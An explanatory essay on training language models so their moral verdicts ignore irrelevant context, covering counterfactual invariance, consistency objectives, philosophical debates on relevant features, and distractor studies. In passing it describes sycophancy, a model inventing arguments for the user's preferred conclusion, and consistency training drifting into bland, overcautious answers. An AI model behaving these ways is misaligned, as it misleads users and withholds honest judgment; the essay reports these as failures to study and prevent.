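# Training language models to keep moral judgments unchanged by irrelevant context

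## What it means for a moral judgment to ignore irrelevant context

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. People ask these chatbots whether an act is right, wrong or acceptable, or which of two acts to choose. The model's answer is its moral judgment, or verdict. A verdict should depend on the act and the circumstances that bear on it, but it can also depend on an unrelated, unpleasant anecdote earlier in the prompt. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured shifts of this kind in several models. Researchers would like to train models to ignore irrelevant context, but a model can do this by giving the same verdict every time, even when relevant circumstances change.

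### A colleague, a report and some bins

Suppose a model is given this case: "A colleague presented a junior's report as his own. Is that wrong?" It answers "wrong" with probability 0.80 and "acceptable" with probability 0.20. When a sentence about foul-smelling bins outside the office is added before the case, the probability of "wrong" rises to 0.92. When the case instead includes the fact that the junior had asked the colleague to do this, the probability falls to 0.25. These numbers are made up for illustration, but descriptions of foul smells are among the texts that Shaw and colleagues put before moral cases.

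The smell is a nuisance feature, meaning a feature of the prompt that the designer has decided should not affect the verdict. The sentence that introduces it is a distractor. The case alone is the clean prompt, and the case with the bins is the wrapped prompt. They form a counterfactual pair because they differ only in the nuisance feature. The junior's request, by contrast, plausibly changes what the colleague did, so the case with the request and the case without it form a relevant-change pair, meaning two versions that differ in a fact that should be able to change the verdict.

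A cue is similar to a distractor. It is text that suggests one answer without giving valid evidence for it, such as "I don't see anything wrong with what he did." Most of the controlled training experiments in this field use cues on factual multiple-choice questions, so their results may not hold for moral cases.

As a model writes, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Shaw and colleagues use these probabilities to measure the model's verdict. They have the model choose between two labelled answers, add up the probabilities of tokens that differ only in capitals and spaces, and divide each answer's sum by the total for both. If "wrong" gets 0.60, "Wrong" gets 0.12 and the variants of "acceptable" get 0.18 in total, the probability of a "wrong" verdict is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. They also run each case with the options in both orders and average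 the results, because models can favour an option for its position.

In the running example, the most likely answer is "wrong" both with and without the bins, so someone who reads only the model's final answer may see no effect. But the bins raise the odds of "wrong" from 4:1 to 11.5:1. In a closer case, such as one where the clean prompt gives "wrong" a probability of 0.45, a shift of that size would change the answer from "acceptable" to "wrong".

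### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave the requirement a formal statement. Write x for the case, z and z′ for two settings of the nuisance feature, and f for whatever one reads off the model, here the probability of "wrong". The model is counterfactually invariant to the feature if

f(x with z) = f(x with z′)

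for every case and every pair of settings. In words: change the nuisance feature, leave everything else as it was, and the output stays put. With z as "no bins" and z′ as "bins", the example model gives 0.80 on one side and 0.92 on the other, so it fails.

Veitch and colleagues were writing about ordinary datasets, such as product reviews, where this condition is hard to check. The dataset has the review a customer wrote, but not the one she would have written in a better mood. Much of their theory concerns what to do without that second version. The condition is easier to check with prompts, because an experimenter can write both versions.

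Invariance differs from accuracy because its definition doesn't refer to the right answer. Suppose the answer key for the three versions of the case is "wrong", "wrong", "acceptable". The example model's most likely answers all match the key, so it has perfect accuracy, but it still violates invariance. A model can also satisfy invariance while giving inaccurate answers, as some made-up competitors show.

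| Model | P("wrong"), clean prompt | P("wrong"), with the bins | P("wrong"), with the junior's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Always answers "wrong" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable but very lenient | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| What training should produce | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The model that always answers "wrong" satisfies the equation. Its answer doesn't depend on the bins or the user's opinion, but it doesn't depend on the junior's request either, and the same model would condemn someone for returning a lost wallet. This constant-answer problem affects every method that rewards giving the same answer. The lenient model also satisfies the equation, although most people would presumably think it far too easy on the colleague.

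Invariance also differs from agreement with people. Suppose developers score a model by how well it predicts the verdicts of a human panel, which judges the same cases in a clean room and in a room that smells of garbage. If the smell makes the panel harsher, a model that predicts the panel's verdicts perfectly in both rooms must judge the same case differently depending on the room, which violates invariance. Whether smells actually affect people this way is disputed.

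### The human experiments

Situationism is the view, held by some philosophers and psychologists, that small features of a situation sway moral conduct much more than we like to think. Shaw and colleagues cite two well-known situationist experiments. Robert Baron reported in 1997 that pleasant smells in shopping malls, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful, and Kenneth Mathews and Lance Canon reported in 1975 that lawnmower noise made them less helpful. Both studies measured whether people helped, not how they judged other people's acts.

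The disgust experiments are closer to the running example. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) describes the classic ones. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust at an ordinary word ("take" or "often"). These people then judged the same transgression more harshly when its description contained their word. Simone Schnall and colleagues found that a novelty foul-smell spray also made people's judgments harsher. A filthy work area and a revolting film clip had the same effect, but only on people who pay a lot of attention to their own bodily states.

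Landy and Goodwin then pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments. The average effect was d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in units of standard deviation, and 0.2 counts as small. Published studies averaged 0.17 and unpublished ones 0.03. After they corrected the published results for publication bias (the tendency to publish experiments that find an effect), the average effect was −0.01.

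Direct replications have also found little or no effect of taste or cleanliness on moral judgment. In one famous study of 57 people, a bitter drink made moral judgments harsher by more than a full standard deviation. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people. On a scale from 0 to 100, average wrongness ratings were 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after sweet fruit punch. *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?* (Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan, 2014) reran two experiments in which cleanliness had softened people's judgments and found no such effect, though its samples were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

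Some recent papers still report an effect. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) reports a pooled effect of 0.40, but this includes studies of people who are easily disgusted by temperament. For disgust induced by an experimenter, the effect is 0.30. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, where Landy and Goodwin had found larger effects, and it does not include the bitter-drink replication. Results also vary enormously between studies. In *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 36 students judged the same cases under different odours. They judged acts of harm more harshly with a fishy smell than with a strawberry smell (d = 0.41), but neither set of judgments differed reliably from those made with plain water. Judgments about contamination, where disgust would be expected to matter most, did not reliably change.

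So any effect in people is probably small, and nobody should describe a smell-sensitive model as merely copying a well-established human bias. The effect in models could still be large, because a model learns from writing and could pick up a link between foul surroundings and harsh words from stories, whether or not real smells make people judge more harshly.

### Why ordinary training leaves the fault in place

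Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of text. They then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of prompts with chosen answers, adjusting the model's internal numbers to make those answers more likely. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely.

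Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out what these two procedures have in common. Fine-tuning maximises

Σ log p(y | x),

a sum over training examples of the log-probability of the chosen answer y given its prompt x. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of expected rewards, again with one term per prompt. Neither sum has a term that compares the answer to one prompt with the answer to another.

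In the running example, suppose the training label is "wrong" for both the clean and the wrapped prompt. The loss on each (the quantity training tries to make small) is minus the log of the probability of "wrong", which is 0.223 for the clean prompt and 0.083 for the one with the bins, or 0.306 in total. A model that gave "wrong" a probability of about 0.858 both times would have the same total, so the loss does not distinguish a model that the bins affect from one that they don't. The smell even lowers the loss on the wrapped prompt, because it pushes the model toward the labeled answer, and ordinary training favors lower loss whatever the reason for it.

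One could reply that if developers keep training on both prompts with the label "wrong", both probabilities climb toward 1 and the gap closes by itself. Pres and colleagues grant that ordinary objectives can produce consistent behaviour when the data are regular enough, the model is flexible enough and the examples cover enough cases. They doubt that the examples do, because developers have already used much of the public internet and models still change their answers to suit the user. Coverage can easily run short for moral judgments, since a dataset may include smelly bins but nothing about a broken lift or a delayed train.

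### Scoring answers in groups

Pres and colleagues propose to score related answers together. Their consistency function, φ, takes a group of prompts with the model's answers. A relation R determines which prompts belong together, and a relation S defines how their answers must be related. The function returns 0 if the answers satisfy S and −1 if they don't. In the bins example, R holds when two prompts describe the same case and differ only in the smell, and S holds when the verdicts are the same. Their own worked example is sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer toward what the user appears to believe or want. In that example, R groups prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences.

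A developer can then treat consistency as a soft constraint by maximising the ordinary objective plus λ times the average of φ, where λ sets how much consistency counts. Another option is to make consistency a strict condition, which in practice means discarding inconsistent answers when the model is in use. A third is to find the nearest set of consistent answers and train the model toward those.

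Suppose φ draws one answer to each prompt and checks whether the two match. In the running example, the chance of a match is 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.08, or 0.752. For the model that training should produce, with 0.80 on both prompts, it is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.68. The better model scores lower because two draws from an uncertain verdict often disagree, while a model that always answers "wrong" gets a perfect score. This φ therefore rewards certainty as well as invariance, which pushes the model toward a constant answer. Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids this problem, and Pres and colleagues describe the ideal as two nearly equal distributions when they discuss irrelevant facts about a user's background.

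It does not rule out the constant answer, which also has equal probabilities. Pres and colleagues warn that a model may settle into bland or overcautious behaviour that never contradicts itself, and they advise also training on an ordinary objective or keeping the model close to where it started. Their paper argues for a programme and does not test it on moral verdicts, so experiments are needed to find out how well these safeguards work there.

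The other protection is to demand change where change is due. If g is an alteration to the prompt, invariance is the demand that f(g(x)) = f(x). Equivariance is the demand that

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)),

where g′ is a specified change to the output. When g adds the bins, g′ should do nothing. When g adds the junior's request, g′ should lower the probability of "wrong", and the constant answer fails at once. Pres and colleagues illustrate equivariance with facts: a model that has learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan should reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in the country's feudal period. Logic supplies g′ there. Moral cases are looser, since no rule says that the request should bring 0.80 down to 0.25 and not to 0.35. A designer can usually ask only that the verdict be able to move, and perhaps that it move in the right direction.

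Pres and colleagues accept that this approach moves the difficulty from writing good answers to writing good relations. They think writing relations is easier, because checking whether two answers fit together takes less work than producing the right one. This is an advantage for moral questions, since people who disagree about whether the colleague did anything wrong can still agree that the bins are irrelevant. But someone has to specify R, and whether a feature of a case matters is often much less obvious than it is with the bins.

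## Deciding which features a judgment should ignore

Every method for training this dependence out of a model teaches it to ignore a list of features that somebody chose beforehand. If the list is wrong, successful training makes the model worse. Suppose a developer puts "foul smells" on the list because of cases like the colleague and the bins, then trains the model until smells never affect its verdicts. A user then asks whether it is wrong to leave rotting rubbish under a neighbour's bedroom window. The smell is the main reason this is wrong, but the developer has trained the model to ignore it.

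Philosophers have argued for decades about whether general rules can specify which features matter morally. Their arguments rule out some ways of listing those features, but don't produce a complete list.

### Same case, same verdict

Most philosophers accept some version of supervenience, the claim that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second embezzlement would also have to be wrong if it matched the first in how much was stolen, how it was done, how much customers trusted the manager and everything that followed. In a version of the claim about judgments, anyone who treats two situations as morally different while believing they are alike in every other way has made a mistake. Even philosophers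 who doubt that there are moral facts can accept this version.

A moral judgment should ignore the order of the answer options, because swapping them changes nothing about what the colleague did. A model that condemns him when "wrong" is option A and excuses him when it is option B has judged the same act in two ways. An anecdote about a stranger's lunch is nearly as safe to ignore if it comes before the case, where Shaw and colleagues put their distractors.

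Supervenience is much less help with features inside the case. It requires only that cases judged differently differ in some way, so it would allow a model to condemn the colleague if he gave his presentation on a Monday and excuse him if he gave it on a Tuesday. Listing a complete description of every possible act, with a verdict for each, would not pick out the relevant details, which is what the developer needs help with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), both sides of the debate refuse to count such a list as a set of moral principles, partly because it would be full of irrelevant detail.

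The British philosopher R. M. Hare set a stronger requirement, which he called universalizability. A person who says "I ought to do this" is committed to the same verdict on anyone in a relevantly similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells an example in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says that he ought to imprison A, he accepts a principle under which C ought to imprison him. B can't exempt himself by pointing out that he is B, because a mere difference of identity is never relevant.

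So changing the colleague's name from Tom to Daniel should not change the verdict. Changing it from Tom to Fatima is a harder case, because the new name also suggests a different sex and perhaps a different religion. Sex and religion are general features, so universalizability alone doesn't exclude them. To expose an artificial distinction, Hare asked whether the speaker could sincerely accept the same rule if he were the person it was applied to.

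Hare also distinguished universality from generality, which people often confuse. A rule is universal if it mentions no individuals, and general if it covers a wide range of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is just as universal as "always tell the truth", but it is more specific. A developer can therefore write a narrow rule, such as "ignore smells when judging who took credit for office work", without giving anyone special treatment.

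### Reasons that change with the case

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, which in its more cautious form holds that good moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of principles. The main argument for it is holism about reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives examples of both. That an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it, as a protest, if the law interferes in people's private lives. It may be considerate to wipe the sweat from someone's brow, but if he is a torturer at work, this is hardly a reason to do it. Particularists think the torture stops the considerateness from being a reason at all, not that a bigger reason outweighs it.

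If holism is true, a fixed list of nuisance features is unsafe, because any feature on it might matter in a case nobody thought of. The rubbish under the window is one such case. A fixed list of relevant features is also unsafe, because any feature on it might not matter in some unforeseen case. The junior's request normally makes the colleague's act less bad, but not if the colleague had threatened to sack him unless he asked.

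Generalists, who think that moral thought depends on principles, can reply by adding exceptions to a principle, such as "killing is wrong, except in self-defence". But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that this exception needs its own exception, for people who overreact when they defend themselves, and particularists suspect that the list of exceptions never ends.

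A better reply accepts holism but denies that it supports particularism. The bearing of a fact may change from case to case according to a rule that someone could write down. On one reading of Kant, for example, another person's happiness counts in favour of an act when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. This principle is holist because it makes the relevance of happiness depend on the case. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, go further. They argue that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless there were a finite number of possible reasons, with a finite number of conditions that switch them on or off.

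Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue similarly that people could never have learned to use the word "right" unless right acts had something in common. Dancy replies that people learn the word "bird" from typical birds and then apply it to penguins, which can't fly. If he is right, a model might learn from examples which features matter even though no developer could write the rule down. This would help with training, but a developer building counterfactual pairs still has to decide what to vary.

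Open-ended exceptions matter less in training a model than in philosophy, because the developer can restrict a rule to one type of case. "Ignore smells" fails quickly, but "Ignore smells when judging who took credit for office work, unless the smell has something to do with the work" may hold for every case the developer is likely to write. The generalist reply therefore supports rules with conditions attached, but not a simple list of words to ignore.

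Another objection to particularism is that if anything can matter in the right context, the colour of the colleague's shoelaces seems to have the same standing as theft. Some particularists answer that certain facts are reasons by default. On this view, pain is bad unless something explains why it isn't, while shoelaces matter only if something explains why they do. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that all but the most modest versions of this distinction are implausible or fail to solve the problem. A modest version is enough for building a dataset. Smells have seldom mattered in disputes over credit, so a developer can begin by assuming that they don't and then look for exceptions. Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* also discusses weak particularism, a middle position on which some considerations count in favour in one case and against in another, while others always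 count the same way. If weak particularism is right, some entries on the list are much safer than others.

### Sorting the candidates

Features that are rarely relevant to a moral judgment include the order of the options, the layout of the prompt, the format of the answer and unrelated anecdotes. Formatting can still matter, for example when a user asks whether it was rude to send a message entirely in capitals.

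New facts about consent, harm or the available alternatives are usually relevant. The junior's request is a fact about consent. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and learns on the way that her child has had a medical emergency. The news changes keeping the promise from right to wrong.

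People disagree about whether a moral judgment should ignore names, demographics, the user's opinion, vivid emotion and family ties. Each of these should make no difference in some cases but can matter in others.

| Feature | Should make no difference | Can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Whether the colleague who took the credit is 35 or 50 | Whether the person who took sweets from a shop is 4 or 40 |
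| Name | Whether the colleague is called Tom or Daniel | Whether an employee signed a form with her own name or her manager's |
| User's opinion | A bystander sees nothing wrong with what the colleague did | The junior himself says that he was happy with it |
| Vivid emotion | The user describes the case in a furious tone | The target of a practical joke was sobbing and begging for it to stop |
| Family ties | Whether an examiner is marking a stranger's essay or his niece's | Whether a man who ignores a child's hunger is her father or a passer-by |

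Whether a judgment should ignore age depends largely on whether the question is about wrongness or blame. Many people would say that a four-year-old can do something wrong and deserve little or no blame for it. If a developer asks raters only to choose "wrong" or "acceptable", some will judge whether the act was wrong and others will judge whether the child is to blame.

The user's opinion is hard to classify because the same words can be an irrelevant cue or a relevant fact. "I don't see anything wrong with what he did" is no evidence about the colleague when a bystander says it, but it is close to consent when the junior says it. Consent after the event is still weaker than a request before it. Under a rule to ignore opinions, the model would ignore the junior's statement along with the bystander's.

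People disagree more deeply about whether a judgment should ignore family ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who follows the principle "don't lie to your friends" but lies to strangers. He is consistent, but many people would object that a moral principle should be impartial, while others think we owe more to the people close to us. Neither collecting more facts about the case nor training a model on it will settle this disagreement.

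### The question changes the list

A feature may be irrelevant to whether something is wrong but relevant to what someone should do about it. In one conversation that Tennant and colleagues describe, a model advises a guest to expose a resort's unethical practices, and the guest replies that she has no WiFi and is leaving in two hours. Her lack of WiFi has no bearing on whether the resort is behaving badly, but it matters a lot to what she should do that afternoon.

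Whether a judgment should ignore the user's identity also depends on the question. Tennant and colleagues list identity among the distractors that a morally robust model should ignore, along with emotional tone and small talk. That seems right when the question is whether the colleague acted wrongly. But if the user asks what to do about him, it matters whether she is his manager, the junior or a visitor from another company, because each has different duties and options. In the study's conversations the user asks for advice, so a rule that models should always ignore the user's identity is poorly suited to the question being asked.

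A user's preferences can also change what an adviser should recommend without changing how bad someone's behaviour was. If a junior says he would rather keep the friendship than get the credit, an adviser has good reason to recommend talking to the colleague privately over making a formal complaint, but the colleague's behaviour is no better. Tennant and colleagues accept that an adviser has to understand what the user wants, and object only when a model invents arguments for whatever conclusion the user prefers. A developer therefore needs to specify which question and which type of case each rule applies to.

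### Several facts at once

Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues published a roadmap in *Nature* in 2026 for testing moral competence in language models. As UAB Reporter (2026) explains it, a model shows moral performance if it gives appropriate answers, and moral competence if it gives them because of morally relevant considerations. Testing only the answers does not solve what the roadmap calls the facsimile problem, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises as the possibility that a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments.

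One difficulty is moral multidimensionality. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie is part of a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. One proposal is to write test questions in which both relevant and irrelevant details can be varied. A competent model's judgment should change when the surprise party is added, but not when Monday becomes Tuesday. The proposal also calls for repeating each scenario in different wordings and formats, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question when the format changes from multiple choice to a brief open-ended reply.

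Relevant facts also interact, so changing one at a time can mislead. Here are made-up probabilities of "wrong" that a sensible model might give in the running example.

| | Colleague made no threat | Colleague threatened the junior's job |
|---|---|---|
| Junior made no request | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Junior asked him to present it | 0.25 | 0.93 |

The request lowers the probability by 0.55 when there is no threat, but by only 0.02 when there is one. A developer who looked only at cases with threats might conclude that requests are a nuisance feature, and one who looked only at cases without threats might require that a request always soften the verdict. Both would train the model to make mistakes. The bins should not change any of the four probabilities.

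Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Five features that can each be present or absent give 32 versions of a single case, and ten give 1,024. A developer has to choose which combinations to test, based on some reason to suspect an interaction. Threats combined with consent would be an obvious place to start.

### Writing and checking a rule

A usable rule specifies the type of case, the question, the feature and the known exceptions. For the smell of the bins, the rule might be "When judging whether someone was wrong to take credit for office work, ignore smells in the surroundings unless they relate to the work or to how the person took credit." The developer then writes several cases of that type, with and without the smell, because a feature that is irrelevant in one case may matter in another.

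Models can help find exceptions, and the evidence that they can pick out relevant facts has quickly become stronger. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard moral vignettes, but that several did significantly worse than humans when the relevant facts were hidden among irrelevant details. By July 2026, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reported that models identified substantially the same relevant features with and without added noise. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), frontier models wrote marking guides for moral analyses of cases. Their guides covered 83–89% of the considerations in human-written guides and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations.

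A model is a good critic of a proposed rule, because if it suggests a silly exception, the developer loses only a few minutes. It is a worse choice for approving rules, because it may miss a consideration that people would have raised, and it may be the same model whose judgment the developer is trying to correct.

People should therefore confirm that the added text leaves the verdict unchanged. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), an early study of context, suggests one way to collect their ratings. The researchers asked 29 students 117 yes-or-no moral questions, some about a bare action, such as "kill", and others about an action with context, such as "kill time". They scored each question by the share of students who answered yes, took the absolute difference between the scores for the bare and longer versions, and found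 that context significantly changed the answers.

It surely does, but a developer shouldn't copy the test. An absolute difference can't be negative, so if raters are even slightly inconsistent, the average will be above zero even when the added words have no effect. A better test would keep the sign of each difference and compare it with how much scores change when people rate the same text twice. Killing time is also a different act from killing, not the same act with more context, so this pair can't be used to test whether a distractor is harmless.

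To decide what belongs on the list, the developer needs to show each rater both versions side by side and ask whether the added text *should* make a difference. Showing the clean prompt to one group and the wrapped prompt to another only measures whether the text influences people. People might judge the colleague more harshly after reading about the bins and still agree, on seeing both versions, that the bins are irrelevant. Raters should also say how wrong the act is, since a shift from "fairly bad" to "very bad" wouldn't change a verdict of "wrong".

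Five raters are too few, because even if they all agree that a feature is irrelevant, that is weak evidence that it is uncontroversial. Suppose that one person in five would consider the added text relevant. The chance that none of n randomly chosen raters would is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 33% for five raters, 11% for ten and 4% for fourteen.

When raters disagree, the developer should record the split and the raters' reasons instead of taking a majority vote. Sometimes a reason reveals a missing exception. If one rater says that the smell matters because the report was about the office's rubbish, the developer can add that exception to the rule and ask again. Other disagreements will remain. Haas and colleagues warn that moral norms vary between cultures and suggest that culturally specific evaluations may be necessary, so even a unanimous panel from one country may not reflect how people elsewhere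 would judge.

Features whose moral relevance is still disputed should stay out of the invariance set, the counterfactual pairs on which the model is trained to give the same verdict. They should also stay out of the relevant-change pairs, because nobody has established that the verdict should change.

This caution can leave a bias uncorrected. If the developer leaves names out because raters disagree about whether sex or religion can ever matter, a model that judges Fatima more harshly than Tom will go on doing so. The developer can often avoid this by narrowing the rule. People who disagree about whether religion can ever matter may all agree that it has nothing to do with who wrote a report. In that case, the developer can add the Tom and Fatima pair to the invariance set for that type of case.

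## Measuring how far irrelevant context moves verdicts

Once a developer has decided what a model should ignore in a given type of case, she can measure how much it affects the model's verdicts. One comparison isn't enough, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. If the model excuses the colleague on the clean prompt and condemns him when the prompt mentions the smelly bins, the smell may be the cause, but the model might also have condemned him on a second run of the clean prompt.

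### The paired test

The experimenter starts with counterfactual pairs, which present the same case, question and instructions with and without the distractor. It helps to add a third version that replaces the distractor with a neutral text of similar length. Any extra text can change a model's verdict, so without this version she can't tell whether a description of smelly bins affects the verdict because of its content or its length.

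She shows the model each version with the answer options in both orders and averages the results. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.90 when it is option A and 0.70 when it is option B. If she used one order for the clean prompt and the other for the wrapped prompt, the model's preference for option A would look like a 20-point effect of the smell.

Some systems reveal the probabilities of the next token, so she can read the probability of a verdict directly. With others, she has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the true probability is 0.80, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.14 with eight answers and 0.04 with a hundred. In the running example, the bins raise the probability by only 0.12, so she would learn very little from eight answers to a single case. Chance errors partly cancel when she averages over hundreds of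 cases, which is why large studies need only a few answers per case.

Finally, she runs the clean prompts again, with the same settings and the same number of answers, and compares the two clean runs as if one of them contained the distractor. Any difference is the noise floor. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words, reduces this noise. But Tennant and colleagues point out that commercial models are not entirely repeatable even at temperature zero.

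Researchers need to measure the noise floor, meaning how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, separately for each model. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models play 100 characters and answer 30 questions from a standard questionnaire on moral attitudes, ten times per question, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average standard deviation between repeated answers to the same prompt was about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for the noisiest models, a 33-fold difference. In every model, answers varied more between characters, with a standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04. This variation isn't a fault in itself, since a model playing a character ought to answer in character, but a company that gives its chatbot a persona just for the tone of voice may also be changing its moral views.

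### Mean shift, flip rate and moral action

The simplest summary of a paired test is the mean shift. For n cases, it is

(1/n) Σ [P("wrong", wrapped) − P("wrong", clean)],

the average change in the probability of "wrong". The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict differs between the two versions. These can give very different impressions of the same data.

Suppose a developer runs 100 cases with and without a distractor and records one verdict for each version. The distractor turns 12 verdicts from "acceptable" to "wrong" and 10 from "wrong" to "acceptable". The share of "wrong" verdicts rises by 12 − 10 = 2 percentage points, but the flip rate is 22%. If she reports only the mean shift, the distractor will seem to have had little effect.

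Now suppose that rerunning the clean prompts flips 8 of the 100 verdicts, 14 fewer than the distractor flips. If we treat the two flip rates as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 24 points, so she can conclude that the distractor changes some verdicts. She has no evidence that it makes the model harsher, because 22 tosses of a fair coin split 12–10 or more unevenly 83% of the time. She also can't attribute 14 particular flips to the distractor, since some of the 22 verdicts would have flipped anyway.

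A distractor can also have a real effect without pushing the flip rate above the noise floor. In the running example, two answers to the clean prompt disagree 32% of the time, but an answer to the clean prompt and an answer to the wrapped one disagree only about 25% of the time. The flip rate is below the noise floor because the bins make the model more certain, but the effect still shows up as a mean shift of 12 points. A developer therefore needs both numbers, and should compute them from probabilities where these are available.

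Some tests ask the model to choose between two actions instead of judging one. For cases in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, Shaw and colleagues use the marginal moral action probability, or MMAP:

MMAP = p(follows) / (p(follows) + p(breaks)).

A lower MMAP means more rule-breaking. The MMAP, like the probability of "wrong" in the running example, leaves out everything else the model might write, so a distractor could make the model refuse more often without changing the MMAP.

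### Picnics, hairdos and a drunk at the station

Shaw and colleagues assembled 30 short texts and 30 photographs as distractors, with ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative of each. The texts came from a collection of anecdotes that human readers had rated for pleasantness. A positive one describes a picnic, a neutral one describes brushing out an elaborate hairdo after a party, and a negative one describes a drunk at a train station who reeks of urine and grabs your sleeve. The researchers excluded extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty. They also excluded anecdotes with a moral.

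They put the texts before cases from three datasets. In the first, MoralChoice, the model says what it would do in 687 clear-cut situations, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. The second has 500 questions about whether an act is wrong, sampled from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. The third has 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The model judges other people's behaviour only in the last two.

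This was the average MMAP in the clear-cut situations. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | No distractor | Positive text | Neutral text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
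| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama showed the largest effect. Shaw and colleagues describe its drop with negative text as over 30%, or 29.7 percentage points. But neutral text alone lowered its score by 20.5 points, so most of the drop came from putting any anecdote before the case, and the negative tone accounts for the remaining 9 points. Qwen is better evidence that emotional tone matters, because positive and neutral texts slightly raised its MMAP while negative ones lowered it by 12 points.

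When the models judged other people, negative text often made them harsher. Qwen's average probability of "wrong" on the Norm Bank questions rose from 11.9% to 33.1% with negative text and to 16.9% with neutral text. On the Reddit posts, Shaw and colleagues emphasise that negative text raised the probability of the verdict that everyone was at fault by up to 7.1 points, but some much larger shifts went the other way. Qwen's probability for the verdict that the poster was at fault fell from 48.5% without a distractor to 22.1% with neutral text and 12.4% with negative text. Negative text therefore made Qwen far more lenient towards the person asking, and this 36-point fall was larger than Llama's. The claim that negative text makes models more disapproving holds up fairly well for short questions but poorly for long posts.

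The verdicts of GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, moved much less. In the clear-cut situations, negative text lowered its MMAP by a tiny but statistically significant 1.1 points. In the two sets about other people's behaviour, 19 of its 24 shifts from the no-distractor condition were not significant, including all 15 on the Reddit posts. The five significant shifts were on Norm Bank, where neutral text raised the probability of "wrong" from 29.0% to 35.5% and negative text raised it only to 32.8%. Extra text apparently affected the model's judgments a little, but the unpleasantness of the text can't explain the effect.

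Photographs had weaker effects than text. Shaw and colleagues tested them on two small models, and the largest average drop in MMAP from a negative photograph was 1.1 points.

### Small talk with stronger models

Tennant and colleagues tested four leading commercial models in conversation: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 200 dilemmas, a user asked whether to do something and gave one reason for it and one against. They varied the order of the reasons, whether the user gave them in one message or two, whether the user stated a view, and whether the user added a further remark. This produced 60 versions of each dilemma, or 48,000 conversations across the four models. Another model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Its scores exactly matched human ratings 86% of the time, while two human raters matched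 each other 94% of the time.

The irrelevant remark was small talk, such as a comment on the gorgeous weather. It moved each model's average score by less than 0.03. Writing the remark in capital letters made no difference. The test could detect changes, since a relevant new fact moved the average by as much as 0.66 in the everyday dilemmas.

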